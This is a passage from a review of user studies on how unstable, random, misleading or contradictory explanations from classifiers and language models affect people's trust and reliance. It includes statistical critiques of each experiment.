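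#### Who noticed

Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the updated model used "very different features". In the loan experiment with improving reasons, the low-similarity group agreed more than the high-similarity group by 0.42 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.69). For mushrooms, the difference was 0.20, and its interval just included zero. The medium-similarity group's difference of 0.23 was clearer. In the experiment with worsening reasons, there was no reliable difference across the whole sample.

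The people who noticed the change were mainly those who had learned how the original classifier worked. Wang and Yin had chosen the first 15 cases so that the same three patterns kept recurring, such as "credit score good and income $40,000–$60,000, so no default". A questionnaire halfway through tested whether participants had learned these patterns. In each experiment, fewer than three in ten answered all three questions correctly (98 people in the mushroom experiment, and 112 and 120 in the two loan experiments). Among those who did, the low-similarity group noticed more change even when the reasons got worse (a difference of 0.48). In everyday use the patterns would be less repetitive, so people would probably learn less and miss more of the changes.

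#### Self-reported trust changed, but reliance did not

Wang and Yin measured reliance as the share of cases in which a participant's final answer matched the classifier's prediction. They compared the first 15 cases with the last 15 and found that the changed reasons had no reliable effect on reliance in any experiment, even among participants who had understood the original classifier. In the mushroom experiment, self-reported trust showed no reliable change either.

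In the loan experiments, self-reported trust rose when the reasons became more sensible and fell when they became less sensible. The table compares the low-similarity group with the high-similarity group, giving differences in standard deviations with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Everyone | Those who had understood the original classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, improving reasons | 0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | 0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) |
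| Satisfaction, improving reasons | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | 0.69 (0.22 to 1.14) |
| Trust, worsening reasons | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) |
| Satisfaction, worsening reasons | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) | −0.61 (−0.98 to −0.20) |

Neither loan experiment establishes an effect on trust across all participants, because both whole-sample intervals for trust include zero. However, their estimates differ by 0.47 standard deviations, and if different people took part in each experiment, the interval for that difference is roughly 0.13 to 0.81, which excludes zero. Trust therefore likely depends on the direction of the change, though the size of each effect is uncertain.

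The effects look about twice as large among participants who had understood the original classifier. They took the test before the update, so selecting them doesn't undo the random assignment. But each subgroup has only about 40 people per condition, and the intervals overlap heavily with those for all participants, so the true difference could be much smaller.

The result for reliance is also uncertain. If its estimates were about as precise as those for trust, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations could easily have gone undetected. The measure may also understate the effect, because it counts cases in which people agreed with the classifier from the start. Suppose someone's first guess matches the classifier's prediction in 70% of cases, and they switch to the classifier's answer in half of the rest. They agree with it 85% of the time. If they become warier and switch in only 40% of the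 remaining cases, agreement falls to 82%, so a ten-point drop in the switching rate appears as a three-point drop in agreement.

Wang and Yin acknowledge this problem. They also calculated how often people switched when their first guess differed from the classifier's prediction, and found that changes in this rate correlated with changes in agreement at 0.63 to 0.69. They take this as a sign that agreement largely reflects willingness to follow the classifier. Correlations of that size mean the two measures share less than half of their variation, so there could still be a small effect on switching.

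Steady reliance can be a problem when the explanations give people reason to doubt the classifier. In the experiment with worsening reasons, the explanations began to attribute the classifier's predictions to the month of the loan and the borrower's state. Like the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" and "Host", this is a reason to worry about how the classifier will do on new cases. People reported less trust but continued to follow it about as often. Following it led to few mistakes here because it was right on 12 of the last 15 cases, but participants hadn't been told it was that accurate.

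Wang and Yin argue that they probably measured the largest effect that changing explanations can have, because they picked simple explanations, repeated the same patterns and made the changes obvious. If reliance didn't change then, it seems unlikely to change when the differences are subtler. That argument is reasonable for updates, but the stakes were low. Participants earned $1.80, plus four cents for each correct answer if they got at least 55% right. Wang and Yin warn that the results may not hold for experts or for high-stakes decisions such as a doctor's.

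### Why a bigger change can make a classifier seem more accurate

To find out how changed reasons affect trust, Wang and Yin used path analysis, which fits several regressions together to test a proposed chain of causes. For the mushroom experiment, they proposed this chain:

less similar reasons → more perceived change → higher perceived accuracy → more trust

They tested it on the 98 people who had understood the original classifier, and every link was statistically significant. Surprisingly, the middle link showed that the more people thought the reasons had changed, the more accurate they believed the classifier had become. The same link appeared in both loan experiments, including the one in which the reasons got worse. Participants never learned whether any prediction was right, so they had no direct evidence that accuracy had improved.

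Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an update to be an improvement, as they do with new versions of products, and so treat a big change as a big improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found a similar bias in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Their participants corrected an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls, then judged whether the updated agent played better. People tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had told those who compared the two versions that updates could make the agent worse. Showing the old and new agents side by side, in a situation where they behaved very differently, reduced this bias.

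The evidence for the middle link, between perceived change and perceived accuracy, has a weakness. Wang and Yin randomised how much the reasons changed, but not how much change people perceived. Participants rated both perceptions in the same final questionnaire by saying how strongly they agreed with statements. Someone who tends to agree with statements would score high on both, so the ratings could correlate even if neither belief caused the other.

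Every link in the chain was significant, but the changed reasons showed no overall effect on trust in the mushroom experiment. Wang and Yin suggest that another effect worked in the opposite direction and cancelled this one out. A simpler possibility is that the effect was too small to detect, because the effect that passes through a chain is the product of its links. Suppose that less similar reasons raise perceived change by 0.4 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of perceived change raises perceived accuracy by 0.3, and that each standard deviation of perceived accuracy raises trust by 0.5. The overall effect on trust is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06 standard deviations, far too little to detect with 98 people in three groups.

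For the loan experiments, Wang and Yin also considered whether perceived change affected trust by altering how well the reasons fitted what people already knew. People who perceived more change thought the fit had improved in one experiment and worsened in the other, as intended. Self-reported trust was higher when the fit was better and when perceived accuracy was higher, but fit had the stronger effect. This explains why trust moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, even though perceived change raised perceived accuracy in both.

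Fit affected perceived accuracy only when the reasons got worse. When the reasons improved, the correlation between fit and perceived accuracy was just 0.135. Wang and Yin think this is because people expect a classifier to use sensible evidence, so they give it no extra credit when it does but lose confidence when it doesn't. In the path analysis, fit was the only factor that significantly affected reliance. This suggests some people may have followed the classifier less because its reasons made less sense, although the comparison between the randomly assigned groups showed no reliable difference.

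Rerunning an explanation doesn't update the classifier, so people would have no obvious reason to think it had become more accurate. Fit with prior knowledge could still matter, but all six features on Alice's two lists would seem relevant to most people. The loan experiments suggest that if she saw the lists months apart, the change might hardly affect her trust in the classifier. They can't show what would happen if she saw them together, because no participant saw two explanations of the same case.

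### Charts that fluctuate when the input changes slightly

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust* (2023), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested how an explanation's sensitivity to small input changes affects trust. Their classifier placed secondary-school students in one of six grade bands, from A+ to F, using ten facts such as study time, absences and past failures. Participants saw a student's details, the predicted grade band and a LIME chart of the reasons for it. They then saw updated charts after two successive small changes to the student's details, and predicted a new student's grade band themselves.

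Wang and colleagues simulated stable explanations by altering the feature weights only slightly from one chart to the next, and unstable ones by making the weights fluctuate considerably. They recruited 30 participants through their own social networks, and each participant did both kinds of task. After each task, participants rated five statements, such as "The ML explanation system is trustworthy", from 1 to 5.

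The ratings did not differ significantly between stable and unstable charts, but scores on the behavioural measure were significantly higher for stable charts (t = 3.842). With 30 people who each did both conditions, the average difference was 3.842/√30, or about 0.70 standard deviations of the individual differences. Chance is unlikely to produce an effect that large, but it isn't clear that the effect is about trust.

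#### Trust or success at the task?

Wang and colleagues define behaviour-based trust as the share of a participant's decisions that were "appropriate". Participants had to work out a new student's grade band from what they had seen, so an appropriate decision seems to be simply a correct one. The measure doesn't capture reliance, because participants had no prediction for that student to accept or reject.

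Another part of the same study supports this reading. Wang and colleagues used the same behavioural measure to compare accurate charts, inaccurate charts and no charts. Scores were significantly lower without charts, for both LIME and SHAP. The researchers interpret this as less trust. But people can't trust or distrust an explanation they don't have, and the more natural interpretation is that participants predicted less well because they had less information. Unstable charts could lower the score for a similar reason. If the weight of "absences" varies widely between nearly identical students, it is harder to work out how absences affect the grade.

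If so, the experiment is better evidence about the accuracy of people's decisions than about their trust. It suggests that unstable explanations can make people worse at a task without changing the classifier's accuracy, so testing the classifier alone would not reveal the harm.

The absence of an effect on self-reported trust is also weak evidence. Responses to the same five statements did not differ significantly with or without a chart, so the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of a chart that fluctuates.

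Each participant also did only two tasks with stable charts and two with unstable ones, out of 16 in total. If each task involved one decision, a person's score in each condition could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the result may depend heavily on which students Wang and colleagues chose. The conditions probably differed in accuracy as well as stability. Wang and colleagues built the stable charts from explanations they had adjusted to match the true importance of the features, and large fluctuations would move at least some of the unstable charts away from it.

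These results and Wang and Yin's could both be true of the same users, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and Yin asked about trust in the classifier and recorded how often people agreed with it. They found an effect on what people said but not on what they did. Wang and colleagues asked about trust in the explanation system and recorded how often people decided appropriately, and their results appear to be the opposite.

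### Explanations that never settle on the right rule

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a system in which a classifier explains its predictions during training and a person corrects its mistakes. They ran a small experiment to test whether explanations affect the trust of people who watch a classifier learn.

Seventeen undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course judged a classifier that sorted black-and-white images of three by three pixels. The students knew that an image was positive if its two top corners were white. They watched three sessions of five rounds each, which differed only in the explanations shown. In every session the classifier received the same images and made the same predictions, which were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

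- The first session had no explanations.
- In the second, explanations highlighted the two most relevant pixels, and from the fourth round onwards these were the two top corners.
- In the third, the highlighted pixels never settled on the top corners.

After each session, Teso and Kersting asked each student whether the system had eventually learned to classify images correctly, whether it had learned the correct rule, and whether the student wanted to check it on ten more random images. The table shows the share who said yes to each question, with the number of students in brackets.

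| Question | No explanations | Settled on the right rule | Never settled on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies correctly? | 65% (11) | 76% (13) | 29% (5) |
| Learned the correct rule? | 35% (6) | 65% (11) | 12% (2) |
| Want to check ten more images? | 82% (14) | 71% (12) | 41% (7) |

The first row matters most for trust in the classifier. The classifier's predictions were identical in all three sessions, yet 13 students believed that it had learned to classify correctly when the explanations settled on the right rule, and only 5 did when the explanations never settled on it. Doubts about the explanations evidently made students doubt the classifier too. Teso and Kersting consider this appropriate. They interpret the last row to mean that fewer students in the third session wanted more evidence because they were confident enough in their distrust.

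The paper reports no statistical tests, but its counts are enough to put bounds on the p-values. On the first question, at least eight more students changed from yes to no between the second and third sessions than changed from no to yes. A sign test gives a p-value between 0.008 and 0.08, depending on how many changed each way. For the second question, the range is 0.004 to 0.02. The evidence that bad explanations lowered trust is therefore fairly good for such a small group. The evidence that good explanations raised it is weaker, since only two more students thought the classifier was accurate with good explanations than with none.

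The experiment can't separate instability from error. The explanations in the third session did not settle, but they were also wrong, and the students could see this because they knew the rule. A fourth session, in which the explanations settled early on the wrong two pixels, would have helped. If trust had fallen just as far in that session, the likely cause would be error, not instability. Wang and Yin's results favour error as the cause, because trust in their loan experiments depended on whether the new reasons made sense, not just on how much they had changed.

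The order of the sessions could also have affected the answers. Teso and Kersting do not report varying it between students, and if everyone saw the good explanations first, the bad ones may have looked worse by comparison. The predictions alone also gave students little evidence that the classifier had learned anything, because one that guesses at random between two classes gets the last two images right a quarter of the time. People who had seen a long record of correct predictions might give less weight to the explanations.

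### Repeated runs on the same classifier and input

In all three experiments, a user could find an innocent reason for a new explanation.

| Experiment | Classifier | Input | What could account for a new explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin | Retrained | A new case each time | The announced update |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | Slightly edited | The edit, or the explainer |
| Teso and Kersting | Still learning | A new image in each round | What the classifier had just learned |
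| Repeated runs | Same | Same | Only the explainer |

When an explanation changes between repeated runs, no update to the classifier accounts for the change, and this could affect trust in two opposite ways. People who realise that the explainer must have caused the change might stop trusting the explanations but continue to trust the classifier. People who don't distinguish the explainer from the classifier might conclude that the classifier makes decisions arbitrarily, and trust it less than they would after an update. Wang and Yin's argument about an upper limit doesn't cover this second possibility because, although they made the changes as large as they could, they also gave people a good reason for them.

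As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured how users' trust responds when an explanation changes, although it is hard to be sure that none exists. Hwang and colleagues measured variation in SHAP explanations but did not test users, and they leave how to communicate that variation to non-experts for future work. Some researchers remove the variation before anyone sees it. For example, in their tests with simulated users, Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the features it picked most often.

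The closest recent evidence is about language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people relied less on a model's answers when the explanations were inconsistent, even if the answer was correct. With inconsistent explanations, they asked follow-up questions 43% of the time and spent about 77 seconds on a question, compared with 22% and about 57 seconds with consistent ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had people think aloud as they used a model, and they said inconsistencies were among the features that influenced their reliance.

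These results suggest that people react to inconsistency when they can see it. Readers can spot an inconsistency within a single reply, but two differing SHAP lists each look sensible until someone compares them. An inconsistency in a reply is also a reason to suspect the answer, because the same model wrote the answer and the explanation. Variation from SHAP's sampling gives no such reason, because the sampling plays no part in the classifier's prediction.

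#### What an experiment on repeated runs would need

The explanations should come from a real explainer. Researchers could rerun SHAP on the same cases with one unchanged classifier, as Hwang and colleagues did. Two groups of participants would see the same cases and predictions, but one group would see two runs that differ and the other would see two runs that agree. Participants should know that nobody has changed the classifier or the application, because otherwise many would probably assume an update.

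The two lists would have to be equally plausible. If one run gives income as the main reason and the next gives the month of the loan, trust might fall only because the second reason looks silly. A pilot study like Wang and Yin's could identify features that people find equally relevant, so that the explanation can change without becoming less plausible. Another group could see explanations that change to less plausible features, which would show whether instability or implausibility matters more.

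It also matters whether people see one run or two. A loan officer normally gets one explanation for each applicant. If Alice's list differs from the next applicant's, the officer can't tell whether the applicants differ or SHAP drew different records. Instability might then go unnoticed, or make the classifier's behaviour harder to learn. An experiment that shows two runs side by side would test how people react when they discover the instability. To test how it affects people who never find out, an experiment would show one run per case and vary the amount of random variation between groups.

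Researchers should measure trust in the explanation and trust in the classifier with separate questionnaires. They should also have participants make a first guess before seeing each prediction, and report results separately for right and wrong predictions. If people who see unstable explanations reject more of the wrong predictions and no more of the right ones, the instability has improved their decisions.

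Finally, the experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

participants, where σ is the standard deviation between people. Suppose the share of cases in which people follow the classifier has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| True difference in how often people follow the classifier | Participants per group |
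|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 |
| 5 points | 251 |
| 3 points | 697 |

Wang and Yin had about 120 to 137 people per group, enough to detect a difference of around seven points on these assumptions. An experiment with only extreme cases like Alice's could use fewer people, but it would exaggerate the problem for ordinary applicants. On the German credit data, the top three features differed in only 28% of pairs of runs. If a change in the top three made people follow the classifier ten points less often, and other changes had no effect, the average effect across randomly chosen pairs would be 2.8 points. Detecting that would take about 800 people per group.

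## Experiments with random, misleading or contradictory explanations

People who see a single explanation can judge whether its reasons make sense, but cannot tell whether another run would give the same reasons. Several experiments have given people random, misleading or contradictory explanations. None reran LIME or SHAP on the same case, but they indicate which faults people notice and how their trust changes.

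### Random words and meaningless highlights

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to pick out offensive tweets with a classifier's help. One classifier was right on 97% of test tweets and another on 76%. A third classifier was right on only 3% because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels.

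Some participants saw faithful explanations, which highlighted the four words that most influenced the classifier. Others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw only the prediction. To check that the two kinds of highlighting differed, Papenmeier and colleagues gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers gave the same label as for the full tweet in 97% to 100% of cases with the faithful words and in 72% to 77% with the random words. Guessing would achieve 50%.

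A completely unstable explainer would produce random highlighting. The tweets had 14 or 15 words on average, and two random draws of four words from 15 share only about one word. Their average Jaccard index is about 0.17, almost the same as the 0.18 that LIME scored for one of the sepsis patients. (LIME was choosing from 600 features there, so its lists still overlapped far more than chance would predict.) But participants saw only one draw per tweet, so they couldn't see that the words would change.

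Each participant first labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again with one classifier's predictions on screen. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid responses, or about 32 for each combination of classifier and explanation. The researchers measured self-reported trust as the average score on a 19-item questionnaire. Their behavioural measure was how often people replaced their own correct label with the classifier's wrong one, as a share of the opportunities to do so.

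| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Gave up a right label for a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do. Whatever the explanation, people trusted the 97% classifier most and the 3% classifier least. However, much of that pattern comes from the 3% classifier, which nobody would use in practice. When there were no explanations, lowering accuracy from 97% to 76% reduced trust by 0.4 points. Adding random words as explanations to the 76% classifier reduced trust by the same amount.

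The random words also made the 76% classifier seem less predictable. Participants rated its predictability 2.3 on average with random words and 2.7 with no explanation, although its predictions were the same. As in Teso and Kersting's experiment with students, doubts about the explanation led people to doubt the classifier too.

Faithful explanations didn't raise self-reported trust in any of the classifiers. For the classifier with 97% accuracy, trust was lower with either kind of explanation than with none. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect humanlike reasons, and that even faithful highlights disappoint them because the highlights reflect statistical patterns. The drop at 97% is less certain than the drop from random words at 76%. If the groups were equal in size, the 0.4-point drop at 76% is about 3.2 standard errors and the 0.3-point drop at 97% is 2.4 to 2.7. The threshold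 after the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons is about 2.8, but rounding in the published averages could put the smaller drop on either side of it.

The behavioural results for the 97% classifier seem to contradict the questionnaire. People with faithful explanations gave up correct labels most often (36%), and people with no explanation did so least often (6%). But this classifier made at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each percentage depends on about one decision per person, and the gap between the two groups amounts to ten people at most. Papenmeier and colleagues say that the measure gave ambiguous results and needs further validation.

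The 76% classifier made three or four mistakes per person, so it provides more data. When people's own label was wrong and the classifier's was right, they switched to it 33% of the time with no explanation and 19% with random words. Random words did not make people better at resisting the classifier's wrong predictions, but they did help people correct mistakes they had shared with it (19% of the time, compared with 5% with no explanation). The random words therefore seem to have made people second-guess the classifier generally.

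#### Meaningless is not the same as unfaithful

Random words are usually both unfaithful and nonsensical, so this experiment can't show which fault people reacted to. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, varied only whether the explanations made sense. They showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students also saw red boxes around the areas the classifier had supposedly used. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, either around distinctive features such as eyes, ears and snouts, or around background and vague patches of fur.

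The students then looked at 50 new pictures without labels or boxes and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen sensible boxes or none. The type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the variation in these expectations, a large effect, though each condition had only ten students. When asked to estimate the classifier's accuracy, students who had seen meaningless boxes also gave lower figures than those who had seen no boxes. Sensible boxes didn't raise students' expectations of the classifier on either measure.

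This happened even though the students could tell cats from dogs and so had seen how often the classifier was right. Nourani and colleagues describe the students' lower expectations as underestimates, but those expectations were about new pictures, and a classifier that looks at the grass behind a dog may well do worse on them. The researchers also note that an explanation can look meaningless and still correctly show what a classifier uses, as LIME's list for the newsgroup classifier did.

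The effect may be weaker in ordinary use. The students worked in a laboratory and had to rate how well every set of boxes explained the label, so they couldn't ignore the explanations. But *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations, and points out that human oversight can catch errors only if people consider explanations in enough detail.

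### Plausible explanations for systems that don't deserve trust

If people judge a classifier by whether its reasons make sense, plausible reasons could lead them to trust a bad classifier. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested this with a system that made random predictions. The 162 participants predicted whether people had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. The researchers chose cases that were hard to judge, and half of the system's predictions were wrong.

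An algorithm then wrote a justification for whatever the system had predicted, in these steps.

1. It found the past cases most similar to the current one.
2. If at least 60% of them matched the prediction, it reported that percentage and the features they shared. One explanation said that about 86% of people with similar values also had a low risk of stroke.
3. Otherwise, it listed features and said that the prediction would have been different if their values had been different.

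The percentages were accurate, but the system hadn't used them or anything else about the case. If it had predicted the opposite, the algorithm would have justified that prediction too, much as GPT-4 justified opposite verdicts on the same hotel review.

Participants made their own prediction, saw the system's prediction, and could then change their answer. When the two predictions differed, the odds of switching were about twice as high with an explanation as without (95% interval 1.04 to 4.56 times). Among people who had no confidence in their first answer, an estimated 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without. Among confident people, an estimated 14% switched with an explanation and 10% without.

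People who saw explanations also reported more trust in the system. Their odds of giving a higher trust rating were 2.7 times those of people who saw none (interval 1.4 to 5.3). Stated trust and behaviour moved in the same direction, unlike in Wang and Yin's experiments. This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can increase unwarranted trust in a system. It also shows that users have little protection against instability they can't see, because the system would have given the opposite prediction half the time if run again, but each participant saw one prediction with one sensible explanation.

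#### An explanation that leaves out race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation can match a classifier's predictions closely and still hide what people would object to. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and a classifier outputs "risky" whenever x₂ ≥ 0. If the classifier shouldn't use x₂, a developer can explain it with the rule "risky whenever x₁ ≥ 0". The rule agrees with the classifier in every case and never mentions x₂. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation can be enough to hide a feature this way.

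Lakkaraju and Bastani built such explanations for a classifier that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit a crime. They first asked 47 law students which facts it should and shouldn't use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted past time in jail and past failures to appear in court. The classifier they then trained used race and gender, ignored the two facts the students wanted, and was 83% accurate.

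In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three sets of simpler rules that imitated it. All three imitations agreed with the classifier in 97% to 99% of cases. The students then said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| Shown to students | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
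| Imitation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Imitation | No | No | 70% |
| Imitation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but differences this large would rarely arise by chance. The students' reasons also depended mainly on whether the rules included race and gender. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

LIME and SHAP vary the inputs, so they are more likely to reveal that a classifier uses race. But their explanations can change between runs, which gives whoever runs them another opportunity to choose a favorable one. For example, a bank could run SHAP several times on the same application and show the applicant the list with the most acceptable reasons.

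The six remaining students used a tool that let them ask for different explanations of the classifier, such as one that compared its behaviour for defendants of different races. Only one of the six would have trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that seeing several explanations of one classifier can undo the effect of a misleading one.

#### Wrong answers that keep people's trust

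Language models make persuasive explanations easy to produce. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers to exam-style questions on subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics. A language model had written an explanation for each answer, 10 supporting right answers and 30 supporting wrong ones. After each rating, participants said what they had based it on.

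In about 65% of cases, people said their trust depended on the explanation. In those cases, wrong answers received an average rating of 4.53 out of 7 and right answers 4.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, wrong answers received 4.47 and right answers 5.76.

The near-tie in the first group partly reflects how Fan and colleagues divided the ratings. Someone who spots a mistake will probably say they used their own knowledge, which removes that rating from the explanation group. The two groups together cover more than four-fifths of all ratings, and their combined averages are about 4.5 for wrong answers and 4.9 for right ones, so people could tell the answers apart a little. The experiment had no answers without explanations, so it can't show how much of the trust in wrong answers came from the explanations.

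*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* reports a similar result for explanations of hate-speech classifications, most of them generated by GPT models. When the classification was wrong, average trust was 96% to 98% as high as when it was right. Participants also couldn't reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

That seems to conflict with the offensive-tweet experiment, in which accuracy had the strongest effect on trust. One possible reason is that those participants saw 15 of a classifier's predictions before rating it, so its mistakes could add up. They had also just labelled the same tweets themselves.

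Trust probably also depends on how easily people can check the answer. In the experiment with exam-style questions, trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones. The stroke, rain and water predictions were deliberately hard to assess, and people had little besides the explanation to judge them by. Lending is more like those tasks, because a loan officer may not find out for years whether a prediction of default was right. A plausible list of reasons could therefore sustain trust in a lender's classifier for a long time, even if another run would produce a different list.

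### Contradictions that people can see

Inconsistency can directly affect trust only if people notice it. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of replies from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half the replies were wrong. Half included an explanation, and half included links to sources.

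Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Without links, they raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. (Agreement with wrong answers was higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

The researchers used ChatGPT to write the explanations, and three of the twelve that supported wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Inconsistency therefore removed the persuasive effect of an explanation but left agreement only slightly below the level with no explanation.

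It is tempting to conclude that people punish inconsistency, but the three contradictions had something else in common.

| Theta's wrong answer | What its explanation also said |
|---|---|
| More than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil | Brazil has about 213 million people and South America about 430 million |
| Skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs | Skin is 64% water and lungs are 83% |
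| All mammals except the platypus give birth to live young | Echidnas don't either |

Each explanation contained the fact that refuted the answer. For example, dividing 213 by 430 gives just under half, which shows that the answer is "no". One participant described doing roughly this. People may therefore have rejected these answers because they now knew the right ones, rather than because they disliked the inconsistency. They still accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten, and rated how well the explanations justified it at 5.1 out of 7 on average.

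The experiment has two other limits. The researchers didn't assign the inconsistencies at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. And none of the explanations for correct answers contradicted themselves, so the results can't show whether inconsistency would also make people reject correct answers, though the study that presented language models as companions suggests that it can.

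#### Several answers to the same question

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, came closer to showing people repeated runs. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, and gave them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People with several passages saw either paraphrases of one answer or a mix of both answers, along with an explanation of why they were getting more than one.

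Conflicting passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's ability by about 0.16 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.23), after controlling for factors such as how many passages were right. The passages were fluent and similar in structure, and in a pilot study only about 20% of people knew or guessed the answer, so most participants probably couldn't have told from a single passage whether it was wrong.

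People also adopted the AI's answer less often when its passages disagreed. Among those who saw three passages and had started with a different answer, 19 of 21 adopted the AI's answer when all three passages agreed, and 38 of 54 adopted the majority answer when one passage disagreed with the other two. This is reasonable, because two agreeing passages out of three are weaker evidence than three.

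Conflicting passages also made people read more carefully. People shown two conflicting passages did better on questions about the content, after accounting for how many passages were correct, but there was no significant effect with three passages. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Lee and colleagues therefore suggest showing people inconsistencies instead of hiding them.

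### Do people punish inconsistency or implausibility?

The table sorts the experiments by whether the reasons made sense and whether people could see a conflict.

| Experiment | Did the reasons make sense? | Visible conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 76% classifier | Usually not | No | Trust fell with random words |
| Nourani and colleagues | Not with the meaningless boxes | No | People expected more mistakes |
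| Sadeghi and colleagues | Yes | No | Trust rose |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani, race left out | Yes | No | Far more people trusted the classifier |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Partly | Within one explanation | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Between answers | Ratings of the AI's ability fell |

The first four rows support the view that people react to implausible reasons. Trust fell when the reasons looked wrong and rose when they looked right, even when the system's predictions were guesses. Wang and Yin's loan experiments also fit this view.

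Each passage in the last row was believable on its own, and only the comparison revealed a problem, so implausibility can't explain the result. Visible conflict therefore seems to lower trust by itself, at least when the answers conflict. Plausibility still mattered to some people who noticed the conflict. They chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, and one said that the reasoning "seemed sound" despite the lack of a clear answer.

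If both effects are real, which one applies to Alice depends on what the bank shows her. If she sees one SHAP list, she can judge only whether savings and credit history are sensible reasons to refuse a loan, and they are. If she sees both lists, she might trust the bank's system less because they differ. But the experiments don't cover her case, in which the prediction stays the same and only the reasons change.

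Before their experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses and sorted the differences into five types. In one type, both responses gave the same answer with the same amount of supporting detail, but the details differed. This is close to a classifier giving different reasons for the same prediction. The researchers tested conflicting answers instead because they expected those to affect people's views of the AI most. If they were right, differing reasons for one prediction should have a smaller effect than the 0.16 standard deviations they measured.

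### How far results on chatbots apply to SHAP and LIME

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes a chatbot's explanation as an argument that its answer is correct, which needn't reflect how the model arrived at that answer. The explanation contains facts about the world, such as the population of Brazil, and those facts can show that the answer is wrong. A SHAP list of feature attributions, by contrast, describes how a classifier's output depends on a loan applicant's data. It doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan, so a loan officer can't use two differing lists to work out the right decision.

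Two such lists also don't necessarily contradict each other. The chatbot study counts statements as inconsistent if they can't all be true at once, and Alice's two lists can both be true because each compares her with a different sample of other applicants. They conflict only if the reader takes each one as a complete statement of why the bank refused her. A bank's customers would probably read them that way unless someone explained the role of the background data.

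Users may not draw these distinctions, so some of the chatbot results may carry over. Before their main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine took at least some of its explanations as roughly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea. People who read a chatbot's argument as a description of how it works might likewise take a conflict between SHAP lists as a sign that the system is unreliable.

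Some of the 16 also said they became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer and less confident when it changed one. That habit could mislead a loan officer who reran SHAP and got the same list. The LEAF tests showed that a stable explanation is not evidence that the prediction is right.

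## Experiments that tell users an explanation is uncertain or contestable

A designer who knows that explanations vary between runs can hide the variation by fixing the random seed, reduce it by using more samples or a more stable method, or tell users about it.

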